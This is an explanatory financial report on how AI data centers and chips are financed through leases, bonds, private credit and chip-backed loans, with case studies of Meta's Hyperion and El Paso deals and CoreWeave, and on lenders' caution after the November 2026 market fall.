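# Lenders' closer scrutiny of AI data center and chip debt after the November 2026 market fall

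## What gets built and who lends the money

In early November 2026, banks and credit investors began to look harder at loans for AI data centers and chips. Some banks that had been lining up for such deals a few weeks earlier said they were now reluctant to fund more of them, even with a guarantee (a promise to pay if the borrower does not) from a company as strong as Google. This account comes from unnamed sources in Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). The article appeared on 9 November, four days after a fall in technology shares took $2.5 trillion off the Nasdaq 100 index.

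The loans pay for data centers, which are large buildings full of computers that companies use to train AI models and answer their users' requests. The big cloud companies once owned most of the data centers they used and paid for them out of profits. By 2026, the company using a data center, the company owning it and the investors who had paid for it were often separate parties, linked by leases and loans.

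### The price of one campus

Builders size a data center by the electricity it can draw. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, priced a 200-megawatt campus in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), using figures from March. Such a campus continuously draws as much power as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The building costs roughly $11 million per megawatt, or $2.2 billion. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add about $0.4 billion.

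Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) use 70% of the capacity, or 140 megawatts. At about $40 million per megawatt, including servers, networking and storage, this computing equipment costs $5.6 billion. That brings the whole campus to $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for equipment and a third for the building and its power supply.

Estimates of how the money divides between buildings and equipment vary. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, uses a rule of thumb of one quarter for the building and three quarters for the equipment. *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap* (Patkar, Tyler and colleagues, 2025), from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, puts the split closer to half and half. It includes ordinary data centers,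 counts networking equipment as part of the building, and prices AI hardware at only about $16.5 million per megawatt. Still, equipment takes more than half of the money in all three estimates, and lenders treat equipment very differently from buildings.

### Tenants and owners

The companies behind the best-known AI models had little borrowing power of their own. In March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh points out, OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating, a rating agency's grade of how likely a company is to repay its debts. They got their computing largely through hyperscalers, the largest cloud and computing companies (Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), so in effect they relied on the hyperscalers' credit too. But by November, Reuters was listing Anthropic among the companies whose guarantees backed other borrowers' loans. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius,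 are younger companies that also rent out AI computing capacity but have much weaker finances than hyperscalers.

A hyperscaler can own its campus or lease it. If it leases, the owner is typically a property developer, a real estate investment trust or an infrastructure fund, which borrows against the building. The lender cares more about the tenant than the owner, because the rent repays the loan. The loan depends on a long lease signed by a company with a strong credit rating.

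Leasing also suits the tenant, because it takes little cash at the start and a lease that has not yet begun does not show up as debt. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) compares such a lease to a promise to rent a vacation house for the next five summers, which a bank would not treat like a mortgage. Morgan Stanley found in company filings that the five hyperscalers had promised $1.1 trillion in rent on data centers whose leases had not yet started. The companies will pay that rent from the same cash that covers the interest on their bonds.

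Most of the equipment has been funded differently, as hyperscalers have tended to buy their chips with their own money. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found in July that most AI debt up to then had paid for buildings and facilities, and a smaller part for servers and chips. Loans backed by chips existed, mainly for neoclouds, and were growing.

### Loans, bonds and their prices

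A bank loan is the most familiar way to pay for a building. A data center campus can cost more than any one bank wants to lend to a single borrower, so a few banks arrange the loan, often promising the full sum up front, and then sell parts of it to other lenders, a process called syndication. The arranging banks carry the risk on whatever they have not yet sold.

A bond divides a debt into small pieces that investors can trade. Insurers and pension funds are large buyers. Private credit consists of loans from investment funds and insurers, made outside both the banks and the public bond market. The lender and borrower negotiate directly, and the lender usually keeps the loan until the borrower repays it. Aldasoro and colleagues list the attractions for a borrower as custom terms, speed, and easier renegotiation if something goes wrong, as it may well during construction.

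Developers often use these kinds of debt one after another on the same building. A developer starts with a construction loan. Once the tenant moves in and pays rent, the developer can replace that loan by selling bonds backed by the rents or by the mortgage on the building, which is called securitization. Patkar and colleagues put the average cost of one type of these bonds at around 5.5% since 2022, which they expected to be less than the developers would have paid on unsecured debt. Replacing the loan this way depends on investors wanting to buy the bonds when the building is ready.

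Investors judge the price of a debt by its spread, the extra interest that a borrower pays above a benchmark such as the yield on government bonds. They measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If a ten-year bond sold at its face value of $100 pays $5.50 a year, and ten-year government bonds yield 4.5%, the spread is 100 basis points. If investors grow nervous soon after the sale and demand 150, while government yields stay the same, the company would have to pay 6% on a new bond, so nobody will pay $100 for the old one. The old bond's price falls to about $96.30. At that price, the $5.50 a year plus the gain of about $3.70 when the company repays the full $100 gives the buyer a return of 6% a year.

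This bond now trades below its face value, which traders call par. An investor who holds it for ten years loses nothing if the company pays. A bank that promised a loan at the old spread and has not yet syndicated it is worse off, because it must sell the loan at a discount or keep it.

The example is close to what happened to the hyperscalers. According to a Bank of America analyst quoted by Reuters, the spread on their ten-year debt widened by about 50 basis points between the start of 2026 and early November, compared with roughly 20 for high-quality industrial companies outside AI. Bonds that Meta had issued earlier in the year were trading below par. A rise in the benchmark rate can also push a bond below par, so the price alone doesn't prove that investors were worried about the borrower. 张's *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！摩根士丹利将2027年投资额上调至1.5万亿美元*, a summary of Morgan Stanley research from October,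 reported that total yields on hyperscalers' ten-year bonds had risen by 100 to 180 basis points since the end of 2025. If the two measures are comparable, at least half of that increase came from a general rise in interest rates.

### From cash to borrowing

Hyperscalers turned to the debt markets late. Aldasoro and colleagues found that these five companies had long carried much less debt than other American nonfinancial firms, because their businesses produced enough cash to pay for new investment. Investment then outgrew that cash. By the time the bulletin appeared in January 2026, their free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) had fallen below their capital spending. 王 (2026) reports in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* that by the third quarter of 2026 free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, though still positive at Microsoft.

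The strongest companies could sell new shares instead of borrowing. Alphabet raised just under $85 billion this way in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bank of England. In January, BIS economists had reasonably considered share sales expensive, because new shares dilute the existing owners and AI share prices swing widely. The five hyperscalers also borrowed heavily. They accounted for 3% of outstanding dollar bonds with an investment-grade rating (the safer of the two broad classes) at the end of 2025, and for more than 15% of those issued in 2026 up to early May.

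Bond investors do not like to own too much of any one company's debt. Goldman Sachs' *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role in Data Center* (2026) gives this as a reason for hyperscalers to spread their borrowing across markets and currencies. One of these markets is private credit. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit loans to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, and from under 1% of all private credit loans to nearly 8%. The average AI loan was $169 million, compared with $90 million for other private credit loans.

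AI borrowers paid a spread of 6.2 percentage points, oddly close to the 6.1 that others paid for loans of nearly the same length. The bulletin contrasts this with the stock market, where AI companies' shares were priced for exceptional profits. Lenders may have been underestimating the risk, or shareholders may have been overestimating the future cash. I would put limited weight on this comparison for data centers, because the loan figures cover every company that the data provider PitchBook files under AI, big data or cloud technology, and a $169 million loan is too small to build a data center campus.

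### What Morgan Stanley expected

In July 2025, Patkar and colleagues published the most widely used estimate of the total cost. They forecast $2.9 trillion of spending on data centers worldwide from 2025 to 2028, with $1.6 trillion for hardware and $1.3 trillion for everything else. New power infrastructure would cost at least another $300 billion.

| Expected source of money, 2025–2028 | Amount | Equity or debt |
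|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own cash | $1.4 trillion | Equity |
| Private credit | $800 billion | Debt |
| Private equity, venture capital, governments and other sources | $350 billion | Mostly equity |
| Corporate bonds | $200 billion | Debt |
| Securitized debt | $150 billion | Debt |

Later writers have often repeated the $800 billion figure for private credit, which the analysts reached mostly by subtraction. They subtracted the hyperscalers' cash, the bonds and the securitized debt from the total, which left $1.15 trillion. They assigned 70% of that to private credit because construction projects typically borrow about that share of their cost. They also defined private credit broadly, to include construction and infrastructure lending, so their figure is not directly comparable with the BIS figure of $200 billion. They acknowledged the "guesswork" involved.

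This forecast was soon out of date. In May 2025 Morgan Stanley expected the five hyperscalers to make $486 billion of capital investments in 2027. A year later *AI*, by Cyprys, Gosalia and colleagues, put the figure at $1.12 trillion. It also gave a new estimate of $3.2 trillion for data centers through 2028, with about $1.75 trillion of it from credit. The estimate for private credit had fallen to $700 billion, while the one for investment-grade debt had more than tripled to $650 billion. The new total probably covers three years rather than the four covered by the old one, since the Bank of England labels Morgan Stanley's latest estimates 2026 to 2028. Even the new figures may be low. Morgan Stanley's October estimates for hyperscalers and neoclouds, as reported by 张, add up to about $4.4 trillion over those three years, including leases. By October, hyperscalers had sold about $255 billion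 of unsecured bonds in 2026 alone, more than the 2025 forecast had included for all four years.

Neither Morgan Stanley report predicted that lenders would run short of money. Both disclose that the bank does business with companies it writes about. Patkar and colleagues thought the main danger was a slowdown with a steep fall in interest rates, which would have reduced the flow of savings into insurers and pension funds, but yields rose instead. Cyprys and colleagues came closer to November's trouble by noting that heavy borrowing by a few companies could leave some investors with too much exposure to a single one, though they thought investors had the tools to manage it.

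### Where the debt sits

Van Nieuwerburgh summarizes the 2025 forecast as roughly 60% equity, which is the owners' money and takes the first losses, and 40% debt. That share of debt would be moderate for the buildout as a whole, but equity and debt fund different things. Much of the hyperscalers' cash goes into computing equipment, while much of the outside debt goes into buildings and power supply.

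The forecast includes $950 billion of private credit and securitized debt, excluding the $200 billion of corporate bonds, which are a claim on the whole company. If all $950 billion went into the $1.3 trillion of buildings, debt would fund roughly 73% of them. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates 70 to 80%, the usual range in property lending and in project finance, where one project's income repays the loan and its assets secure it.

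On the 200-megawatt campus, debt of 75% on the building and its power supply comes to $1.95 billion, or only 24% of the full $8.2 billion. But if the tenant owns the chips, the building's lenders have no claim on them, and the tenant can take them when it leaves. Apart from the lease, the lenders' protection is the owner's $650 million investment. If the tenant left and the building lost a third of its value, a sale would leave the lenders more than $200 million short. Some projects have borrowed even more heavily, including Meta's Hyperion campus, where debt came to about 90% of the asset value.

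In June 2026 Morgan Stanley's chief fixed income strategist acknowledged that companies had also begun to borrow against GPUs, which the bank had assumed they would buy entirely with equity (Tirupattur, in *AI Borrowing Creates a New Credit Playbook*). The Bank of England cites a JP Morgan estimate that AI chips may need more than $2 trillion of funding over five years. Most AI debt issued up to July ran for more than ten years, which suits investors in the deepest markets, but nobody is sure a chip will earn money for that long.

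## How the loans were built, 2025 to spring 2026

Most of the loans that lenders began to re-examine in November 2026 were either lease-backed loans on buildings and their power supply or chip-backed loans on computing equipment. Borrowers repay the chip-backed loans with the money customers pay to use the equipment. The best-known lease-backed deal financed Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and Meta reused almost the same structure in El Paso, Texas. The neocloud CoreWeave has borrowed billions of dollars against chips.

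### Who owns Hyperion and who owes the debt

Meta started building its Hyperion data center campus in December 2024 as sole owner. In October 2025 it moved the campus into a joint venture and sold 80% to funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm known for private credit. According to Meta (2025), the development will cost about $27 billion, including buildings, power, cooling and network connections but not chips. Each owner agreed to pay its share of that cost. The Blue Owl funds paid in about $7 billion at the start. Meta, which had already contributed land and unfinished buildings, received about $3 billion from the venture.

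The Blue Owl funds raised most of their money through Beignet Investor, a special-purpose company. Such a company is set up to own a single project and borrow against it, so its sponsor does not directly owe the debt. Beignet sold $27.3 billion of bonds, and the funds added roughly $2.5 billion of their own. *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*, which the environmental law group Earthjustice filed in Louisiana, describes Beignet as an owner of Laidley, the company that holds the campus. Meta rents the campus, and Beignet uses the rent to pay its bondholders.

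The usual figure for Hyperion's borrowing, 90% of the project's value, comes from Van Nieuwerburgh's slides for a talk, *Data Centers* (2026). He divides the $27.3 billion of debt by an asset value of $30.4 billion. That value is higher than Meta's estimate of the development cost, 80% of which would be only $21.6 billion. Interest probably explains much of the difference. At 6.58%, interest on the bonds is about $1.8 billion a year, which would total about $6.5 billion before Meta's rent starts in June 2029. If so, a good part of the debt covers interest and adds nothing that a buyer of the campus would receive.

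In *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*, a newsletter on credit markets, High Yield Harry used what the rating agency S&P had published to try to work out what the bondholders could seize if the payments stopped. The bondholders have first claim on Beignet's lease income and bank accounts. They have no claim on Meta's other businesses and probably none on the campus, because Beignet put its money into the venture as an owner, not as a mortgage lender. High Yield Harry acknowledges that the information is incomplete because the contracts are private.

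### Four-year leases behind a 24-year bond

The bondholders wanted the usual long lease, but Meta wanted to be able to change its plans. They settled on five consecutive four-year leases running from 2029 to 2049, when the last bonds fall due. At each renewal, Meta can give up all or part of the campus. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a generation of computing equipment lasts about four years. Meta can therefore decide whether to move to another site when it has to buy new chips anyway.

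Meta took on most of the construction risk. According to High Yield Harry, Meta cannot leave before the campus is finished, owes the full rent even if the work runs late, and pays any costs above 105% of the budget. The exception is force majeure, meaning events outside any party's control, such as natural disasters.

Oracle signed a 15-year lease on a campus in Abilene, Texas, but owes no rent until it receives the buildings and their utilities. The Abilene lenders can also claim the land, the buildings and about 400,000 Nvidia GPUs. Compared with Hyperion's bondholders, they have a longer lease and more collateral to sell, but a weaker tenant and less protection against delay.

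The bondholders' protection against an early exit from Hyperion is a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if an asset sells for less than an agreed amount when a lease ends. If Meta leaves, the venture puts the campus up for sale. With *G* for the guaranteed minimum and *V* for the value of the sale, Meta owes

max(0, *G* − *V*).

Suppose that at the time of an exit the guaranteed minimum is $24 billion and Beignet still owes $23 billion. If a buyer pays $15 billion, Meta owes the remaining $9 billion. The bondholders get their $23 billion, and $1 billion is left for the owners. If a buyer pays $30 billion, Meta owes nothing. High Yield Harry understands that the guaranteed minimum is intended to stay above the remaining debt throughout. As long as it does, the bondholders should be repaid in full.

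The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, which is long enough to include exits in 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045. After 2045, only one lease remains before the bonds mature. Beignet repays the principal gradually over the life of the bonds, so it won't owe the full amount at once in 2049. But Meta says its payment under the guarantee is capped, and it owes that payment only under "certain conditions" that its announcement does not list.

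S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta, because of this arrangement. According to Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal, a bond's rating follows the tenant's under two conditions. The tenant must be a hyperscaler with a strong rating that leases the campus directly, from a fixed date until the bond matures, and it must back the rent with a residual value guarantee or an absolute guarantee of the lease. An investor in Beignet is therefore mostly judging Meta's credit, and if Meta could not pay the rent, it probably could not pay the guarantee either. Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new* (2025) pointed out that only one agency had rated the bonds.

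### Why Meta paid extra to borrow this way

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed the same amount in its own name at an interest rate 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points lower. Over the life of the bonds, this adds up to more than $5 billion, which Meta pays through higher rent. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet, which he argues supports its credit rating and share price. Investors value Meta like a software company and pay less for companies that own a lot of heavy infrastructure.

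Under American accounting rules, Meta has to count rent beyond the first four-year lease as a liability only if it is likely enough to renew, a threshold Van Nieuwerburgh puts at 70%. It has to count the guarantee only if it will probably have to pay. Meta concluded that neither was likely enough. Van Nieuwerburgh objects that Meta must either stay or leave, so one of the two liabilities is certain to arise.

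This goes a little too far, because Meta would owe nothing if it left and the campus sold for more than the guaranteed minimum. S&P adds nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee because it thinks the campus would be valuable enough without one, IFR reported. Meta's auditor, EY, approved the treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for unusually difficult judgments, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026).

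In ordinary times, S&P can consistently use the guarantee to help justify the bonds' A+ rating and believe that Meta will never have to pay it. But if demand for computing slumped, Meta might well leave, the campus would be worth less, and a debt that S&P had counted as zero could become several billion dollars. S&P has since changed its outlook on Meta and both of Meta's data center vehicles to negative.

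### How thin is a coverage ratio of 1.12?

Lenders to a project usually look first at its debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash available for debt payments divided by the payments due. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, gives a ratio of 1.12 for Hyperion, taken from a version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper on the Brookings Institution's website. The March 2026 draft of that paper does not include the ratio.

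At a coverage ratio of 1.12, Beignet has $112 million in cash for every $100 million it must pay. A fall of about 10.7% in that cash would use up the spare $12 million. A 15% fall would leave Beignet with $95.2 million, which is $4.8 million short.

Schmedders calls this cushion "wafer-thin". That would certainly be true of a hotel or a toll road, where income can easily fall by 11% in a bad year. Hyperion has one tenant under contract, so as long as Meta pays its rent, a gradual decline is unlikely. KBRA, a rating agency, accepted an average ratio of 1.13 when it gave a preliminary BBB rating to $14 billion of notes for a data center in Michigan. There the tenant pays all the operating costs once the building is finished, and the notes can be repaid without any lease renewal. (This appears to be the Oracle-backed campus that Clifford Chance gives as another bond that follows its tenant's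 rating. S&P rated Oracle BBB in February 2026.)

So a low ratio is normal for this kind of deal, and lenders accept it because they trust the tenant. But the ratio offers little protection in the most important case at Hyperion, which is Meta giving up space at a renewal. If Meta gave up a quarter of the campus, the rent could fall by far more than 11% at once, and the bondholders would depend on the guarantee.

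### El Paso, nine months later

In July 2026 Meta used the same structure for a campus in El Paso, with funds run by the asset manager BlackRock replacing Blue Owl. Meta again kept 20%, with a four-year lease and four options to extend it (Meta, 2026). The BlackRock funds hold their 80% through a special-purpose company called Sopaipilla Investor. The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* reported that Fitch, another rating agency, expected to rate the bonds AA-, so this deal had two ratings. The bonds repay principal gradually until November 2048, according to Proximo's *BlackRock, Meta prep $12.3bn Texas DC project bond* (2026).

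| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Bond sale | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Borrower | Beignet | Sopaipilla |
| Capacity | about 2 gigawatts | about 1 gigawatt |
| Development cost, without chips | about $27 billion | about $14 billion |
| Bonds sold | $27.3 billion | about $12.5 billion |
| S&P rating at sale | A+ | A+ (preliminary) |
| Yield at sale | 6.58% | 7.53% |
| Spread over US government bonds | about 225 basis points | 287.5 basis points |

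The main difference between the Hyperion and El Paso sales is the price. The yield rose by about 95 basis points between the two. A wider spread accounts for roughly two-thirds of that, and higher government bond yields for the rest. Business Standard reported the Hyperion spread, citing an unnamed source. The El Paso figures come from Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

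Capacity's *Meta’s $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) interprets the higher yield as compensation for the risks of the project itself. Those risks can explain only part of the increase, because the yield on Beignet's older bonds had risen too. The El Paso bonds yielded 7.53%, about 0.4 percentage points more than Beignet's did on the same day, so Beignet's must have been yielding about 7.1%, up from 6.58% at their sale. That rise accounts for more than half of the gap between 6.58% and 7.53%. It also means that Beignet's bonds must have been trading below par, after trading at 106 in March. Bloomberg attributed the higher yield to technology companies having sold so much debt that investors were becoming less willing to buy more. Investors ordered 1.6 times the El Paso bonds on offer, compared with an average of almost four times for bond sales that year. But the El Paso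 bonds gained in early trading, so there were still buyers at 7.53%.

The bondholders in these two deals face a mismatch between bonds that run for 20-odd years and the four years for which Meta has to stay. Capacity also warns of a mismatch between debt of more than 20 years and chips that last three to five. That warning doesn't quite fit these deals, because the bonds don't pay for the chips, and Van Nieuwerburgh puts the useful life of power equipment at 30 to 35 years. Obsolescence could still hurt the bondholders if the next generations of chips needed more power or cooling than the building can supply.

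Meta disclosed more about its guarantee this time. The guaranteed minimum starts at about $13 billion, only 4% more than the debt, and declines over time. If Meta leaves, it pays at most the difference between that minimum and the property's "fair value" at the time. Fair value is normally an estimate (at Hyperion an independent consultant makes it), and a real sale may bring in less. For example, if Meta left while the minimum was still $13 billion and the debt $12.5 billion, and a consultant valued the campus at $8 billion, Meta would pay at most $5 billion. If the best real offer was $7 billion, the total would be $12 billion and the bondholders would lose $500 million. Van Nieuwerburgh describes Hyperion's guarantee as covering the shortfall on the actual sale, which would prevent this loss. Lenders would have to read the contracts to know whether the payment depends on the estimate or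 the sale price.

### Borrowing against chips at CoreWeave

A chip-backed loan usually begins when a neocloud signs a contract to supply a customer with computing for several years. The neocloud, or a special-purpose company it sets up, then borrows to buy the chips. The customer's payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loan. If the payments stop, the lender can take the chips and sell them. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* compares this to a mortgage, except that most houses hold their value for decades. It estimates that specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against GPUs and other assets.

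CoreWeave arranged one of the largest of these loans in 2024, for $7.5 billion. According to Schmedders, the lenders included funds run by the investment firms Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle, as well as CDPQ, which manages pension money in Quebec. In February 2026 S&P rated CoreWeave B+, four notches below investment grade, while its biggest customer, Microsoft, had the highest possible rating.

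Microsoft accounted for about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to the company's annual report to the US securities regulator, which Schmedders cites. This attracts lenders because Microsoft is about as likely to pay its bills as any company in the world. The risk is that Microsoft only has to pay what its contracts require and can take its business elsewhere when they end. Chicago Booth advises investors to check how a customer can end its contract early, since a ten-year contract is worth little if the customer can cancel it with 90 days' notice.

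He also cites a CoreWeave filing for a separate loan that runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. During those two years, CoreWeave would have to repay the lenders from renewed contracts, new customers or other parts of its business. The risk depends on how much of the loan is left by then, which Schmedders does not give. If CoreWeave has repaid most of it, almost any new customer would bring in enough to cover the rest. Some of the contracts may also last as long as the loan, since the 24-month gap is based on an average.

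### How long do chips keep their value?

There is very little evidence on what used AI chips sell for. The argument that they have short useful lives rests mostly on how fast new ones appear. Chicago Booth says that faster GPUs displace the old ones every two or three years, and that nobody yet knows what a used one is worth. Capacity gives a useful life of three to five years. Van Nieuwerburgh gives four to six, and says resale value is limited because the chips depreciate so quickly. *Where Are They Now?* (2026), in the real estate investment trade magazine PREA Quarterly, warns that GPUs are losing value faster than their leases run.

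The argument for a long chip life is that an old chip still works after a better one arrives. Its owner can move it to easier jobs and will keep it running as long as customers pay more than the electricity and upkeep cost. Van Nieuwerburgh summarizes the optimistic view in the industry as "compute is compute," meaning that if one customer disappears, plenty of others want the capacity.

Big owners also assume a fairly long life for their equipment in their accounts. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta recorded $4.38 billion of depreciation on servers and network equipment that cost about $102 billion. At that rate, it would write off the equipment in a little under six years. But this is weak evidence, because companies choose their own depreciation schedules. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that hyperscalers have lengthened theirs, which increases their reported profits.

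The two cases conflict less than they seem to. A chip could earn money for six years and still sell for a poor price after three, because the buyer would get only its remaining years of use and it would be competing with newer chips. Lenders need to know that resale price, including in a bad year when several borrowers might be selling. Chicago Booth says that if a few of the AI companies that rent chips failed together, their chips would reach the second-hand market at the same time and push prices down.

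Suppose a company buys $1 billion of chips with a $750 million loan and repays $150 million of principal a year for five years. The table compares what the company owes with what the chips might be worth at two illustrative rates of depreciation. In the slow case, their value falls evenly to zero over six years. In the fast case, they lose 40% of their remaining value every year.

| End of year | Loan balance | Chip value, slow case | Chip value, fast case | Lender's shortfall, fast case |
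|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $750 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | none |
| 1 | $600 million | $833 million | $600 million | none |
| 2 | $450 million | $667 million | $360 million | $90 million |
| 3 | $300 million | $500 million | $216 million | $84 million |
| 4 | $150 million | $333 million | $130 million | $20 million |
| 5 | $0 | $167 million | $78 million | none |

In the slow case, the lender could sell the chips in any year and get all its money back. In the fast case, the chips are worth less than the loan from early in the second year until some time in the final year. This doesn't matter while the customer keeps paying. But suppose the customer's contract lasts three years and the loan lasts five, the same 24-month gap as in the CoreWeave loan. When the contract ends, the company still owes $300 million. If it can't find another customer, the lender sells the chips for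 $216 million and loses 28% of what it is owed, before the costs of the sale.

The speed of repayment matters as much as the chips do. If the company paid only interest and left the whole $750 million to the end, the loss after three years would be $534 million. A smaller loan also reduces the loss. High Yield Harry describes a $20 billion deal in which a special-purpose company buys Nvidia GPUs and leases them to the AI company xAI for five years. Debt supplied $12.5 billion, or 62.5% of the money. With that share of debt, the loss after three years in the example would be only $34 million. The lenders in the xAI deal earn about 12% a year, nearly twice what Beignet's bondholders get.

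### What guarantees from chipmakers and AI companies cover

Because used chips are hard to value, lenders have looked for stronger companies to share the risk. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until early 2032, in a deal that Chicago Booth values at $6.3 billion. Chicago Booth describes this as Nvidia underwriting the resale value of its own hardware.

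Nvidia's commitment is closer to a promise of income than a promise about price, because Nvidia has not agreed to buy the chips or repay CoreWeave's loans. There might be no capacity for Nvidia to buy if CoreWeave failed and its data centers stopped running. If $6.3 billion is the most Nvidia would pay, that is just under $1 billion a year, and the total is less than the 2024 loan alone. Still, Nvidia stands to lose money if demand disappears before 2032, so its promise is better evidence than a depreciation schedule that the chips will have a long useful life. Meta has made a similar promise, to buy up to $14.7 billion of computing over five years from a cloud provider if other customers don't take it.

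In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a special-purpose company to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the company sells the chips, and the chipmaker Broadcom covers any remaining debt. This works like Meta's guarantee at Hyperion, except that Broadcom is the supplier and Meta is the tenant. Because of Broadcom's guarantee, the senior lenders, who get paid first, charged little more than they would have charged Broadcom itself. Chicago Booth notes that the junior notes are a claim on the chips rather than on Broadcom.

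Broadcom's promise is weakest when the lenders would need it. If Anthropic stopped paying, it would most likely be during an AI slump, when used chips would be cheap and Broadcom would be selling fewer new ones. Chicago Booth compares Broadcom to the bond insurers of 2008, which had guaranteed more debt than they could cover when so much of it defaulted at once. The timing risk is similar, but the comparison is rather harsh on Broadcom, which has a large business besides its guarantees. How much it can absorb depends on how many such promises it has made, and the total is hard to work out. Chicago Booth considers this kind of supplier support one of the least transparent parts of the market.

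An AI company can also guarantee the rent of a weaker tenant, such as a neocloud. The lender then has two companies to collect from. But the AI company is often the neocloud's main customer, or depends on the same demand, so both could run out of money at the same time. A rent guarantee also ends with the lease and doesn't cover the later value of the building or the chips. Some lenders eventually stopped accepting a well-known backer as enough security, and a loan in Asia backed by Nvidia stalled in November 2026.

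### Why lenders wanted these deals

In 2025 lenders competed to make these loans. Meta's residual value guarantee set off a bidding war to finance Hyperion, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). Beignet's bonds were rated only one notch below Meta's own but paid at least one percentage point more. For investors who believed the guarantee would work, the extra interest was compensation for a complicated structure and a smaller resale market.

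The bonds' price rose from 100 to 110 soon after the sale, and their yield fell to 5.68%. Pimco, a bond manager, had bought nearly $18 billion of them and made about $2 billion. By late October 2026 it had sold about half of its holding.

The deals also suited insurers, which wanted long-term debt backed by assets, and private credit funds, which had raised more than they could easily lend. Van Nieuwerburgh observes that a data center takes a great deal of money in one transaction. These funds like lending to strong companies and don't mind complexity. He adds that few developers were building without a tenant, hardly any existing data center space stood empty, and rents were rising at a record pace. From those figures, a lender in early 2026 could reasonably conclude that another tenant would take over if the original one left, at least for an ordinary building in a good location. That is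 harder to believe for a two-gigawatt campus in rural Louisiana that Meta designed for itself.

Many of these investors bought through private placements, which are open only to large institutions. Data center developers and neoclouds had raised $71.9 billion in 26 such sales since May 2025, The Information reported, citing Dealogic data. A borrower can sell debt this way quickly and publish little. Beignet, for instance, does not have to file annual accounts with the US securities regulator. That hardly mattered to a fund that had studied the contracts before buying, but later buyers had less information.

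As more money became available, lenders earned less for taking risk. Palisar Capital, an investment firm cited by High Yield Harry, said that junior data center debt had paid 12% to 13% two years earlier and now paid 9% for similar risks. By December 2025 one borrower was asking for a loan of 150% of its construction cost, according to Bloomberg's *AI Data Center Boom Sparks Fears of Glut Amid Lending Frenzy* (2025). A lender who agreed would be relying on the finished building being worth much more than it cost.

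Banks were also confident because they did not plan to keep the loans for long. JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG led two loans totaling $38 billion for campuses in Texas and Wisconsin that were meant to supply Oracle and OpenAI. The loans charged 2.5 percentage points over a benchmark rate and ran for four years, with two possible one-year extensions. Oracle's data center leases typically last 15 to 19 years, so somebody else would have to finance the campuses for the remaining decade or more. Hyperion's bond sale was a sign that bond investors would do so, and PREA Quarterly concluded in the summer of 2026 that such sales had pushed back the date when data center owners would have to refinance.

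## Loans that banks could not sell, summer to October 2026

In September 2026, the banks that made the huge construction loans of 2025 still held more of that debt than they had planned. Most of the reported trouble involved campuses leased to Oracle, and it began long before technology shares fell in November.

### How unsold debt blocks the next loan

For the largest construction loans, the lead banks bring in a second group of banks to share the lending commitment before syndicating the loan to other banks and institutional investors. Few data center loans are big enough to need this. S&P Global (2026) found that the average loan in 2025 was $1.2 billion but the median was $40 million.

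Every bank also has exposure limits, which are internal caps on how much it may lend to one borrower, tenant or industry. Suppose a bank allows itself at most $6 billion in loans that depend on Oracle's leases. It promises $4.5 billion of a construction loan, planning to keep $500 million and sell the rest. If it sells the rest, it can lend another $5.5 billion to other Oracle projects. If nobody buys, it can lend only $1.5 billion more, and it may have to turn away the next developer with an Oracle lease even if it is certain that Oracle will pay. The natural buyers are other banks with their own limits, so a few very large loans can use up the limits of many banks at about the same time.

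The bank could cut the price, but selling that $4 billion at 95 cents on the dollar would lose it $200 million, quite possibly more than it earned for arranging the loan. A bank that expects full repayment may prefer to wait, so a slow sale is weak evidence that anyone expects a default.

### $56 billion for one tenant

In autumn 2025 banks arranged about $56 billion of loans for three campuses where Oracle would supply computing to OpenAI.

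| Project | Location | Loan | Lead banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Shackelford County, Texas | $23.25 billion | JPMorgan, MUFG and others |
| Lighthouse | Wisconsin | $14.75 billion | JPMorgan, MUFG and others |
| Jupiter | Doña Ana County, New Mexico | about $18 billion | Sumitomo Mitsui (SMBC), BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs, MUFG |

Bloomberg's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025) names the banks that led the first two loans, and The Edge Singapore gave the amounts in October 2025. Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) reported that a group of about 20 banks was about to start selling the Jupiter debt. All of these details came from unnamed people. MUFG helped lead all three loans, and the second and third came to market within about two weeks of each other.

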